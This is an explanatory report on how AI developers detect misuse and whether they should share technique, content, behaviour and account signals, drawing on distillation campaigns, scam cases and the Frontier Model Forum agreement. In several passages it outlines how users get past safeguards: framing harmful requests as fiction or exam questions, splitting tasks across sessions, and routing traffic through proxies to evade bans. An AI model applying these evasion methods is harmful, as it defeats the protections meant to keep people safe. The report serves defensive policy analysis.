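# Sharing signals of harmful conversations between AI developers

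## What AI developers could share about harmful conversations

A signal is information that one AI developer shares with another to help it find harmful activity on its own service. A developer is a company that builds AI models and offers them to users, either directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. A signal can be as general as a description of a new trick for getting around a model's safeguards, or as specific as the email address of someone the sender has banned. Social networks have pooled digital fingerprints of terrorist and child-abuse images for years, and banks warn one another about fraud. AI developers already exchange some signals, but how much further they should go is disputed.

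The case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cover hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology that could be used for weapons, conventional weapons and the covert copying of Claude's abilities into rival models. People can spread such misuse over several services, while each developer can inspect only what passes through its own, and sometimes not even that. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security, points out that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it.

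### How a developer notices misuse

AI developers first use software to detect harmful conversations. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the kind of safeguards they expect leading companies to use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. A classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks every request before the model receives it, and a second classifier checks the request and the answer together. Either classifier can immediately block the exchange and log it. Repeated suspicious requests logged for an account lead to a suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

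Classifiers miss some harm and flag some innocent use. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text, and tested it on records of AI agents at work. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that monitored the text. The comparison assumes a setting that flags at most 5% of harmless sessions, which would allow up to 50,000 false positives (harmless sessions wrongly marked as harmful) per million.

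According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), human reviewers read a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a warning sign without identifying the intent behind it. Context can also raise concern, since a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern across several conversations.

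If the reviewers find a violation, the company can warn the user, restrict the account or close it, and then look for other accounts held by the same person. The user can appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but this is a poor guide to how often bans are wrong, because most banned users never appeal and the total includes bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

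As a last resort, OpenAI now notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. People began publicly debating where to set that threshold in February 2026, after a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in which, the police allege, an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected the suspect's account in June 2025, that the case had gone to human reviewers whose task included judging whether to refer it to the police, and that the company had shut the account down. OpenAI did not refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Such a ban does not stop a person from using other companies' services.

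### Why a conversation is harder to match than a file

Online platforms already alert each other to harmful files by sharing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. When one company finds an abuse image, it adds the image's hash to a shared database, and other companies check their users' uploads against it without anyone having to send the image. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone slightly alters a picture or video. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a hash database for terrorist material, and Lantern, a child-safety programme, lets platforms exchange signals about accounts too. AI developers also use hash matching on uploads. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited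 Children, the US clearing house for child-abuse reports, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for material without a known hash.

This method works poorly for conversations. People rarely word the same request identically, and a model's answer can vary even when the prompt does not. Someone who gradually coaxes a chatbot over an afternoon leaves no fixed text to match. Some campaigns, however, do repeat the same text. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba attached one fixed prompt to each request in a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A fingerprint of that prompt would have matched for as long as the operators kept the wording.

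The harm in a conversation can also depend on context. A known abuse image is illegal almost everywhere, but no one can tell whether a request for a price quote is harmful without knowing what the buyer wants the goods for. One user Anthropic banned was arranging purchases for what the company believed were Russian defence customers, and each request (a quote, a tender document, a supplier lookup) seemed mundane. A weapons group in Yemen split its work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal its purpose. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the user broke the job into small pieces. If no single piece of text is harmful by itself, a fingerprint of one piece will match either nobody or many innocent people.

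A conversation may also be private in a way that a file in circulation is not. This is true even of a criminal's conversations, because they contain other people's secrets. In one dating-app fraud, targets told AI personas about serious illness and acute distress, so anyone who shared the logs would also disclose what those people had confided.

### Four kinds of signal

Whether a developer can reasonably share a signal therefore depends on how much it reveals about the conversation and the person. Signals can be divided into four kinds, ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

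A technique signal describes or gives an example of a way to misuse a model, without any information about who used it. It is usually a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should make it refuse. A content signal is a prompt or keyword from a conversation, or a fingerprint of either. A behaviour signal is a pattern of use that marks a campaign, such as the timing, volume or source networks of its traffic. An account signal identifies a user, for instance by email address, payment method or account name.

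The order is only rough. A full prompt containing a name and a diagnosis reveals far more than a count of requests per hour, and an IP address may belong to a data centre or to someone's home.

Remler and Hayum use slightly different categories. They write about adversarial distillation, which means querying a model at large scale without authorisation to train a rival model on its answers, and they want to trace particular campaigns. The categories in their CNAS paper correspond to the four kinds as follows.

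| CNAS category | What it covers | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the user asks for and what the model returns | Content |
| Identity | Access keys, email and billing addresses, cards, age of the account | Account |
| Network | Internet address, country, use of anonymising services | Behaviour (close to account when an address points to one person) |
| Behavioural | Volume, templates that recur across many accounts, a quick switch to each new model | Behaviour |

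Their scheme has no separate category for a description of a method that isn't linked to any user. They also classify a hashed prompt as a "noncontent" signal, a label with legal weight in the United States. Under the definitions above, a hashed prompt is a content signal, because its only use is to show that the same words appeared twice.

### A scam group with three suppliers

In a hypothetical case, a romance-scam group of thirty people works out of one office. They use developer A's chatbot to write personas, such as a widowed engineer on an oil rig or a nurse working abroad, each with a home town and a way of talking. They use developer B's chatbot to translate their messages and their victims' replies. Once a victim is attached enough, they use developer C's chatbot to write a message asking for money to cover an expense such as a hospital bill or a customs fee.

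A sees character sketches like those novelists and game writers request every day. B sees affectionate messages between two people who do not share a language, as it would with a real couple. C has the best chance of noticing something wrong. Suppose its classifier flags one payment request, and a reviewer checks the account's history and finds sixty more, each under a different name but all directing money to the same bank account. C closes the group's accounts, but A and B continue to serve the group, so it only has to replace C.

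What C could tell the other two depends on the kind of signal.

| Signal from C | What it contains | What A and B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Scammers ask for payment requests as "dialogue for a short story", in bulk, changing only the names | Both can adjust their classifiers and brief their reviewers. Neither learns which of its own users belong to the group. |
| Content | A fingerprint of the payment message | B can find the group if the message goes through its chatbot for translation. A finds nothing, because the group never uses that text there. |
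| Behaviour | Thirty accounts, all opened in one week, active in the same twelve-hour shift, on one hosting company's network | Both can search for a cluster of the same shape. An honest call centre might fit it. |
| Account | The email addresses and payment cards behind the thirty accounts | Both can find the group in minutes if it reused them. A stolen card leads to its owner, who has done nothing. |

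The more precisely a signal identifies a person, the worse the consequences if C has made a mistake. A and B would waste some effort if C were wrong about a technique, but an innocent customer could lose access to three services at once if C were wrong about an account.

Real groups divide their work in roughly this way. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based studio behind more than 20 dating apps was running over 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude held the conversations. Another company's model suggested replies for the gig workers the studio mixed in among the personas, and an image model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the money involved. Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers concerned.

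OpenAI has seen similar cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) repeats the point, with an influence operation as its example. Leads also come from other kinds of companies. A tip from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about a Cambodian network that used fake dating profiles and fake investment experts. The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic warns that its own selection is not typical of misuse, so these cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

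### Sharing, reporting and response

C is sharing information when it tells A and B what it has found. People often use the term "information sharing" loosely for two other things as well, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to distinguish the three. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

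Information sharing, in the Forum's sense, is continuous and runs in several directions. Companies, researchers and governments tell one another about threats and lessons before problems occur, usually by choice, and they quickly stop if they fear that being open will lead to a penalty or a lawsuit. Incident reporting begins when a particular event meets a defined threshold. The information goes only from the company to a public authority, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it in real time, and is mostly done by the affected company's own staff. In the invented case, C responds when it closes the accounts, and it would report if a law required it to notify an authority of large-scale fraud on its service.

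The distinction matters in practice because much useful information, such as a bulk order of dating personas, a near-miss or a false alarm, is not an incident and falls below any sensible threshold for reporting. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such material better, and that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can itself trigger a duty to report. Its members have an interest in this argument because they would carry those duties. But B and C might well want to hear about A's character sketches, and it is hard to see what A could put in an official report about them.

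There are three main positions on how far voluntary sharing should go. The first is to share widely, pooling fingerprints, behaviour patterns and account identifiers so that when one developer catches a campaign, the others can find it too. Remler and Hayum propose this for distillation. The second is to share only techniques, so that developers learn from attacks on one another without passing on information about their users. The agreement among the Forum's members covers jailbreaks and similar flaws, but also lets them share information about potential threat actors. The third is to build no common database, because its opponents think its errors, leaks and uses for surveillance would do more harm than the extra detections would prevent.

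## The case for sharing signals about accounts and campaigns

People who want developers to share widely argue that each developer may do its job well and still see too little of a harmful group's activity to act on it. A group that spreads its work over five services leaves about a fifth of the evidence on each, and a group that loses its accounts on one service can continue on another where no one knows it. To find the group, developers need information that links its accounts, such as a repeated prompt, a shared payment card or a common network address.

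Sharing signals could also make bans more expensive for the group being banned. A ban costs the group little if it only has to buy a new account. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese service that resells access to American models, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. If one developer's ban led to bans elsewhere, such a reseller would have to replace its accounts, cards and servers everywhere at once.

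Most of the public evidence comes from adversarial distillation.

### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities in this way. Together they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it.

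| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and politically safe replies to questions that Chinese censors dislike | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
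| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The totals come to about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude all day could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic's approximate example of a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its findings with complete and transparent reasoning, as many honest customers' prompts do. It became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

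The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation makes the same point about methods. Distillers ask a model to write out its reasoning, criticise another model's reasoning, grade answers or produce training examples, all of which also have harmless uses. A developer therefore has to judge the whole pattern of requests, and an attacker can reduce how much of that pattern each developer sees by spreading the requests over more services.

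The proxy services already did some of this. Their networks, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", spread traffic over Anthropic's own interface and over cloud platforms that also offer Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

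The campaigns also changed quickly. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A warning written before the switch and held for a week of legal review would have been out of date when it arrived. This is a reason to prefer a standing channel over occasional emails between security teams.

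OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI also blamed China-based companies, including the same three. Google described a single campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. OpenAI noticed that the distillers changed their evasion methods as it added protections. CNAS, which summarises both reports, says that these are only the campaigns the companies detected and chose to disclose, and that the real volume is probably far larger.

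Anthropic attributed the campaigns mainly from its own records, and "in some cases" other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors behaving the same way on their platforms. This is direct evidence that pooling can help establish who was responsible, but Anthropic does not report that a tip from another company led it to any of the three campaigns. A developer with good detection can evidently find a campaign of 13 million exchanges without help. Pooling should matter more for smaller or more scattered campaigns. Anthropic's discovery of the DeepSeek campaign, at less than 1% of the total, suggests that it can find some of those alone too, although nobody knows how many it missed.

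### What cloud providers and resellers hide

Even excellent detection works only on traffic the developer can inspect. Remler and Hayum's paper for CNAS examines the companies that may stand between a developer and the person using its model, and what each company can see.

Cloud providers see nearly everything about the requests they host, but they may not be free to share it. Amazon Web Services promises customers not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the companies that made the models. Customers pay for that privacy, so Amazon cannot drop the promise lightly. Cloud providers also have less to lose from distillation than AI developers do. They earn money whichever model is ahead, and they also host models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

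Routing services can further obscure a customer's activity from AI developers. OpenRouter, for example, gives software makers a single connection to many companies' models and can send each request to whichever is cheapest or best for the task. The AI developer that receives a request may see only OpenRouter's credentials and network address. The service can also split one customer's requests among several developers, so that none of them receives enough to recognise a pattern. OpenRouter could identify the customer, but it has no obligation to tell anyone. A distiller that doesn't want OpenRouter to be able to identify it can run free routing software on its own machines.

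"Transfer stations" resell access to AI models without permission, often through ordinary Chinese shopping sites. The largest reseller of Claude access that Remler and Hayum found had completed over 50,000 transactions. A transfer station can defeat most of the signals a developer relies on. Bought accounts hide the user's identity, constantly changing servers hide where a request comes from, and other customers' coding and translation requests make the traffic look normal.

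A prompt is harder to disguise than its sender's identity, because the model has to receive the prompt to answer it. Whoever hosts the model has the text, even without knowing who wrote it or what else that person sent elsewhere. Prompts are therefore the natural thing for companies to compare. But the host is not always the developer, so a forum of developers alone would miss much of the traffic, and cloud providers and routing services would also have to take part.

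### The forum that CNAS proposes

In June 2026 Remler and Hayum proposed a forum with that wider membership, modelled on GIFCT's hash database for terrorist material. The central mechanism would work like this:

1. A member notices a prompt, or a family of prompts, that looks like part of a distillation campaign.
2. It computes a hash of the text and puts the hash in a shared database. The prompt itself stays with the member.
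3. Other members do the same with their own suspicious prompts.
4. Identical or similar hashes from different members indicate that one campaign is running across several services.

Suppose a distiller sends 10,000 copies of a template to each of three companies: developer A, developer B and a cloud provider. Each company has a few hundred suspicious templates waiting for review and no particular reason to start with this one. Once all three upload hashes of their templates, each can see that the other two also found this one suspicious in the same week. Each would presumably then review it first, look at the accounts behind it and decide for itself what to do.

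Matching prompts by their hashes has two problems. First, the distillers in Anthropic's account sent variations of a prompt, which ordinary hashes would not match, so the database would need some equivalent of perceptual hashes for text. Remler and Hayum write of "similar or matching hashes" but don't explain how a hash of text would reveal similarity. Second, a match is weaker evidence here than it is for GIFCT's members. A platform can look at its user's matching video and see that it is terrorist propaganda, whereas a developer that looks at a matching prompt sees a request for data analysis, which hundreds of people may have copied from the same online guide. The match is convincing only alongside other signals, such as how many accounts sent the prompt and whether they share a payment card.

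Remler and Hayum do want companies to exchange those other signals, but not personal information about legitimate users or commercially sensitive information unrelated to the threat. They ask the US government to confirm that neither competition law nor the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers, prevents these exchanges.

They suggest building the forum on the Frontier Model Forum, with some changes. xAI, the developer of Grok, was not a member, and distillers could concentrate on any large developer that stayed outside. Routing services could join for this purpose only, and would have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models. Smaller developers, which may have little detection of their own, would get published advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact point for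 testing commercial AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) would tell companies what it knows about the people and servers behind the resellers.

Companies can also attack the resellers' infrastructure. Google's Sandra Joyce told a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, that the company had taken down a proxy network called IPIDEA that January. She said this disrupted over 500 threat actors, who had used the network for distillation and to hide their locations. Joyce wanted shared intelligence to lead to more such operations. A takedown can protect every developer without any of them handing over a customer's details, though CNAS warns that resellers replace blocked servers faster than anyone can list them.

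### The US agencies' advice of September 2026

The US government has since reached much the same conclusion. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory warning that AI companies based in China are distilling leading American models (NSA, 2026). The advisory names six companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026): the three from Anthropic's February report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since 2024 and spread their operations across several providers to avoid detection at any single point. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*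 (2026).

Edwards (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* that one of the advisory's three recommendations is to share intelligence across model providers, cloud providers and the services that combine access to several models. Remler and Hayum want the same three groups in their forum. Companies are free to ignore the agencies' recommendation.

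The agencies consider distillation more important than others do. In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, they call these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, had said in April that distillation was unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, pointed to the developers' own innovation and to other ways of acquiring secrets, including hacking and insiders. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. CNAS concedes that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data,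 which no outsider can do.

The case for sharing doesn't depend much on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. If it helps them only a little, a forum devoted to it would be worth less money and effort, but its members would still see more of a scattered campaign than any one of them could alone. Toner is wary of measures aimed only at distillation and favours sharing intelligence about threats in general, partly because this also helps against hackers and fraudsters.

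### How much developers share now

Public accounts of current sharing seem to contradict each other. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg published a story headlined "OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China". Toner cites the story as evidence that the companies share some information about distillation and other threats, but adds that, judging from private conversations, their legal departments advise them to limit this sharing.

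*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Frontier Model Forum's executive director submitted for the June hearing, gives the Forum's position. Members use a private channel to share information about flaws, threats and what models can do. The channel covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and related risks to public safety. Meserole asked for clearer legal guidance, especially on distillation.

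He was blunter when members of Congress questioned him. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not yet talked about how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes from this that American companies are not working together to stop distillation, though it acknowledges some limited cooperation. The people who wrote it had developed a legislative proposal on the subject and support a bill to protect such cooperation, so they have a stake in describing the obstacle as large.

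These accounts are compatible if Meserole's remarks are taken to cover only his organisation, a forum of six competitors, and not what the companies do outside it. Two security teams can share a list of suspicious network addresses without a discussion among all six, and a company can help a rival recognise a campaign without agreeing on a joint response. Most likely, developers exchange clues about particular campaigns case by case, with lawyers overseeing the exchanges, and had no common plan against distillation as of June. Neither Anthropic nor Meserole says how many signals are shared or how many accounts a company has closed because of one.

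Meserole and CNAS also seem to want different things from a channel. CNAS's Remler and Hayum call for rapid, high-volume exchange between the people who run the services. In testimony, Meserole advises Congress to favour meaningful signals over volume, so that important ones do not get lost. A database of hashes might satisfy both, since a computer can compare millions of entries and show people only the matches, but not if too many of those matches are ordinary prompts.

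### From rival companies to other groups

Distillation is an unusually favourable case for sharing, because the developers are its victims. Every exchange a distiller has with a model helps a competitor, and the three American companies treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service for that reason. A developer that warns others about a distiller protects its own industry's lead. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* accepts that Chinese companies abuse access to these models. But it argues that "jailbreaking" or "abuse" would be a better name for what they do, since distillation itself is a standard way to train models. It also warns that the alarm could lead to regulation that serves a few large companies and harms American AI more than China's.

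So the developers' cooperation on distillation is weak evidence that they would work as hard to protect others. A company that spots a romance scam gains little by helping a competitor close the same scammers' accounts. It may do so anyway, as Anthropic did when it passed on its findings about the Chinese dating apps, but a voluntary scheme for sharing signals about fraud would have to rely more on goodwill, reputation or government pressure than one for distillation.

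In other respects the argument carries over well to organised groups. A scam operation or a team of hackers also runs many accounts, replaces those it loses and repeats itself. The signals still mostly concern an organisation. But even the distillation cases involved individuals. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and the proxy networks carried requests from unrelated customers, who could lose their access if another company acted on a list of the network's accounts.

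### Warnings about a single person

The argument is much harder to apply to someone acting alone. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a supporter of wide sharing could reasonably ask whether OpenAI should have warned other developers when it banned the suspect's account.

None of the proposals above would have required it to speak up. The CNAS forum deals with distillation. The bill that Just Security describes, introduced in July 2026, lists six kinds of risk that companies could cooperate on, none of which covers a person planning a shooting. The six include theft by hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.

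A warning to other developers could have helped only if the suspect had used another chatbot, under an email address or payment method included in the warning, and had said something there that the second company would otherwise have overlooked. Hashed prompts would have been almost useless, because one person describing violent thoughts does not repeatedly send the same template. The warning would have had to rely on account signals, which reveal more about a person than other kinds of signals do.

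It is also unclear when a developer should send such a warning. If developers waited until the danger reached the level at which OpenAI now notifies the police, the police would already know. If they acted on less, they would circulate the names of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, its software flags one in 10,000 of them for talk of violence, and reviewers clear nine out of ten of those, leaving 1,000 people. Even if one of them is planning an attack, sharing the list would present the other 999 to other companies as potential killers, including people who were writing fiction or had told a chatbot about their distress.

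A company that another developer wrongly cuts off can have its lawyers challenge the decision, show its contracts and buy from someone else in the meantime, but a private person may never learn why three chatbot providers closed their accounts in the same week. A company that receives a warning about a person can do little except monitor their conversations or block them, whereas the police can visit them, talk to their family and, with a court's permission, search for weapons.

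## The case for sharing attack techniques but not user data

A developer can tell other developers how someone misused its model without identifying the person. People who favour sharing only techniques think this provides most of the safety benefit. A banned user can return under a new name the same day, but once every developer has blocked a jailbreak, it stops working for everyone, including people nobody has noticed yet. Mistakes also do less harm, since no customer loses an account over a wrong report about a technique.

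The case for sharing attack techniques but not user data is strongest where a single answer can do serious damage. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, but explains it when the user presents the request as a half-finished exam paper. Other developers need to know about this technique before someone tries it on their models, but the first user's name would hardly help them. The case is weaker for harms that build up over many ordinary-looking answers. Distillers, for example, mostly ask reasonable questions in enormous numbers, and every large developer already knows this, so sharing the technique would add little.

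### The agreement of March 2025

The best-known attempt to share techniques is an agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working with the Forum to decide what the companies could tell one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). They limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Only members can take part, and sharing is voluntary. The agreement covers three categories of information.

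| Category | What it includes | Could it identify a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, other inputs built to mislead a model, tampering with training data | Rarely, if the sender removes personal details from its examples |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate a model: potential threat actors, routes of attack, technical traces that an attacker leaves | Yes |
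| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control | No |

The agreement therefore covers more than techniques. A "potential threat actor" may be a hacking group known only by a code name or a person identifiable by an email address. Even a jailbreak can identify the user who wrote it if the developer shares it word for word and it mentions an employer or a project. To share only techniques, a developer would have to rewrite its examples and leave out the threat actors.

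The agreement also restricts how members may use the information, and the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses. Members may detect threats, monitor their services for misuse, strengthen safeguards, look for holes in their own systems and prepare for incidents. They may also evaluate models, do safety research, write internal policies and train models more safely, for instance by generating artificial examples to fix a known gap. The list includes "threat actor profiling" under threat detection, so members evidently expected to share some information about attackers.

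Most of the nine uses are allowed only for safety or security purposes. The members are competitors, and a warning that a rival's model can do something alarming also reveals how capable that model is. Without the restriction, a company might reasonably worry that its safety report would reach another company's product team.

### Why the members kept it narrow

The Forum favours a narrow scope mainly because it brings the right people together. If the subject is jailbreaks that help with biological weapons, each company can send the engineers who build defences against them, and those engineers can exchange what they need. The Forum thinks companies will keep taking part if the exchange stays useful to them. It also warns that vague mandates can leave recipients with too much information and no context or indication of urgency. Meanwhile, the people who most need a warning may never get it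 because nobody has the job of receiving it.

Legal review is also easier, because a cleaned-up description of a jailbreak contains nothing about a customer. A company's lawyers still have to consider competition law and trade secrets, and the Forum set up legal and technical arrangements for both.

Trust between the members matters because a report about a technique can hurt the company whose model it concerns. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US government told Anthropic that it would impose export rules. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's officials replied that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could achieve the same thing and that it showed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's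 request and thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had found software vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and Amazon's disclosure harmed Anthropic even though it left out users' names.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum said in its 2025 announcement that it had briefed researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on misuse. This was a modest start, since the material was already public.

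The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, requests that can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. This material includes guidance on what models should answer and sets of test questions, for both biology and cyberattacks.

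Joint work on dual-use prompts may be more valuable than sharing jailbreaks. A question about how long a virus survives in the air could come from a hospital planner or from someone planning an attack, so a developer cannot simply refuse all such questions. If five developers refuse a question and a sixth answers it, a determined user can still get the answer by finding the sixth. Common guidance could close such gaps, and developers could write it without looking at anyone's account.

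In its May brief, the Forum says that the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no figures. A repository could hold a dozen jailbreaks or many thousands, and the recipients may have known most of them already. An outsider judging the agreement would want to know how many of the shared jailbreaks worked on a recipient's model, and how long the recipient took to block them. The Forum could publish both numbers without revealing any techniques.

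### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

A repository of jailbreaks is much more useful if its entries show how dangerous each one is. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about this, and in July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
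- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it.

The scores produce a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere is always level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

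Under this rule, Amazon's finding would also rate 0 if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the rule, though that doesn't make it wrong.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum released its own version, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* (2026), which sets out almost the same four points. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likens it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum has not yet shown that different people would give the same jailbreak similar ratings, but it plans to test this. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework covers only cyberattacks, so members still have no common rating for a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon.

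### Who and what the agreement leaves out

The agreement doesn't cover fraud, self-harm or the grooming of children, although far more people encounter these than an AI-assisted weapons plot. The Forum says it concentrates on risks that existing channels handle badly, and child-safety teams, for example, do already have Lantern. But techniques for getting past safeguards against these everyday harms would be just as easy to share. Suppose a developer notices that teenagers in distress get past its self-harm safeguards by saying the question is for a novel. It could describe this to every other developer in two sentences, without including information about any teenager.

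Adding fraud to the list might not be enough, because an exchange among cyberattack specialists could easily leave out the staff who would know what to do with a new romance scam. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers for Fable 5, for example, exclude fraud and scams unconnected to malware or hacking, and separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics.

Developers outside the Forum don't receive the information either. In February the Forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to 31 July 2026, announces no new member and no change to the agreement. Its November announcement of its rating framework mentions neither. That announcement quotes executives from five of the six members, all except Meta, but the omission is little evidence that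 Meta has left.

Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a separate safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. A standards body could require its members to exchange attack techniques, but it might not.

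The gap in membership matters because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried the same attacks on four leading models. The tests covered cyberattacks, explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. Some developers evidently know how to stop attacks that work on other developers' models, so they have something worth sharing. The tests can't show whether the weaker developers lacked that knowledge or had it and didn't spend the money to use it.

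### Reports from outside researchers

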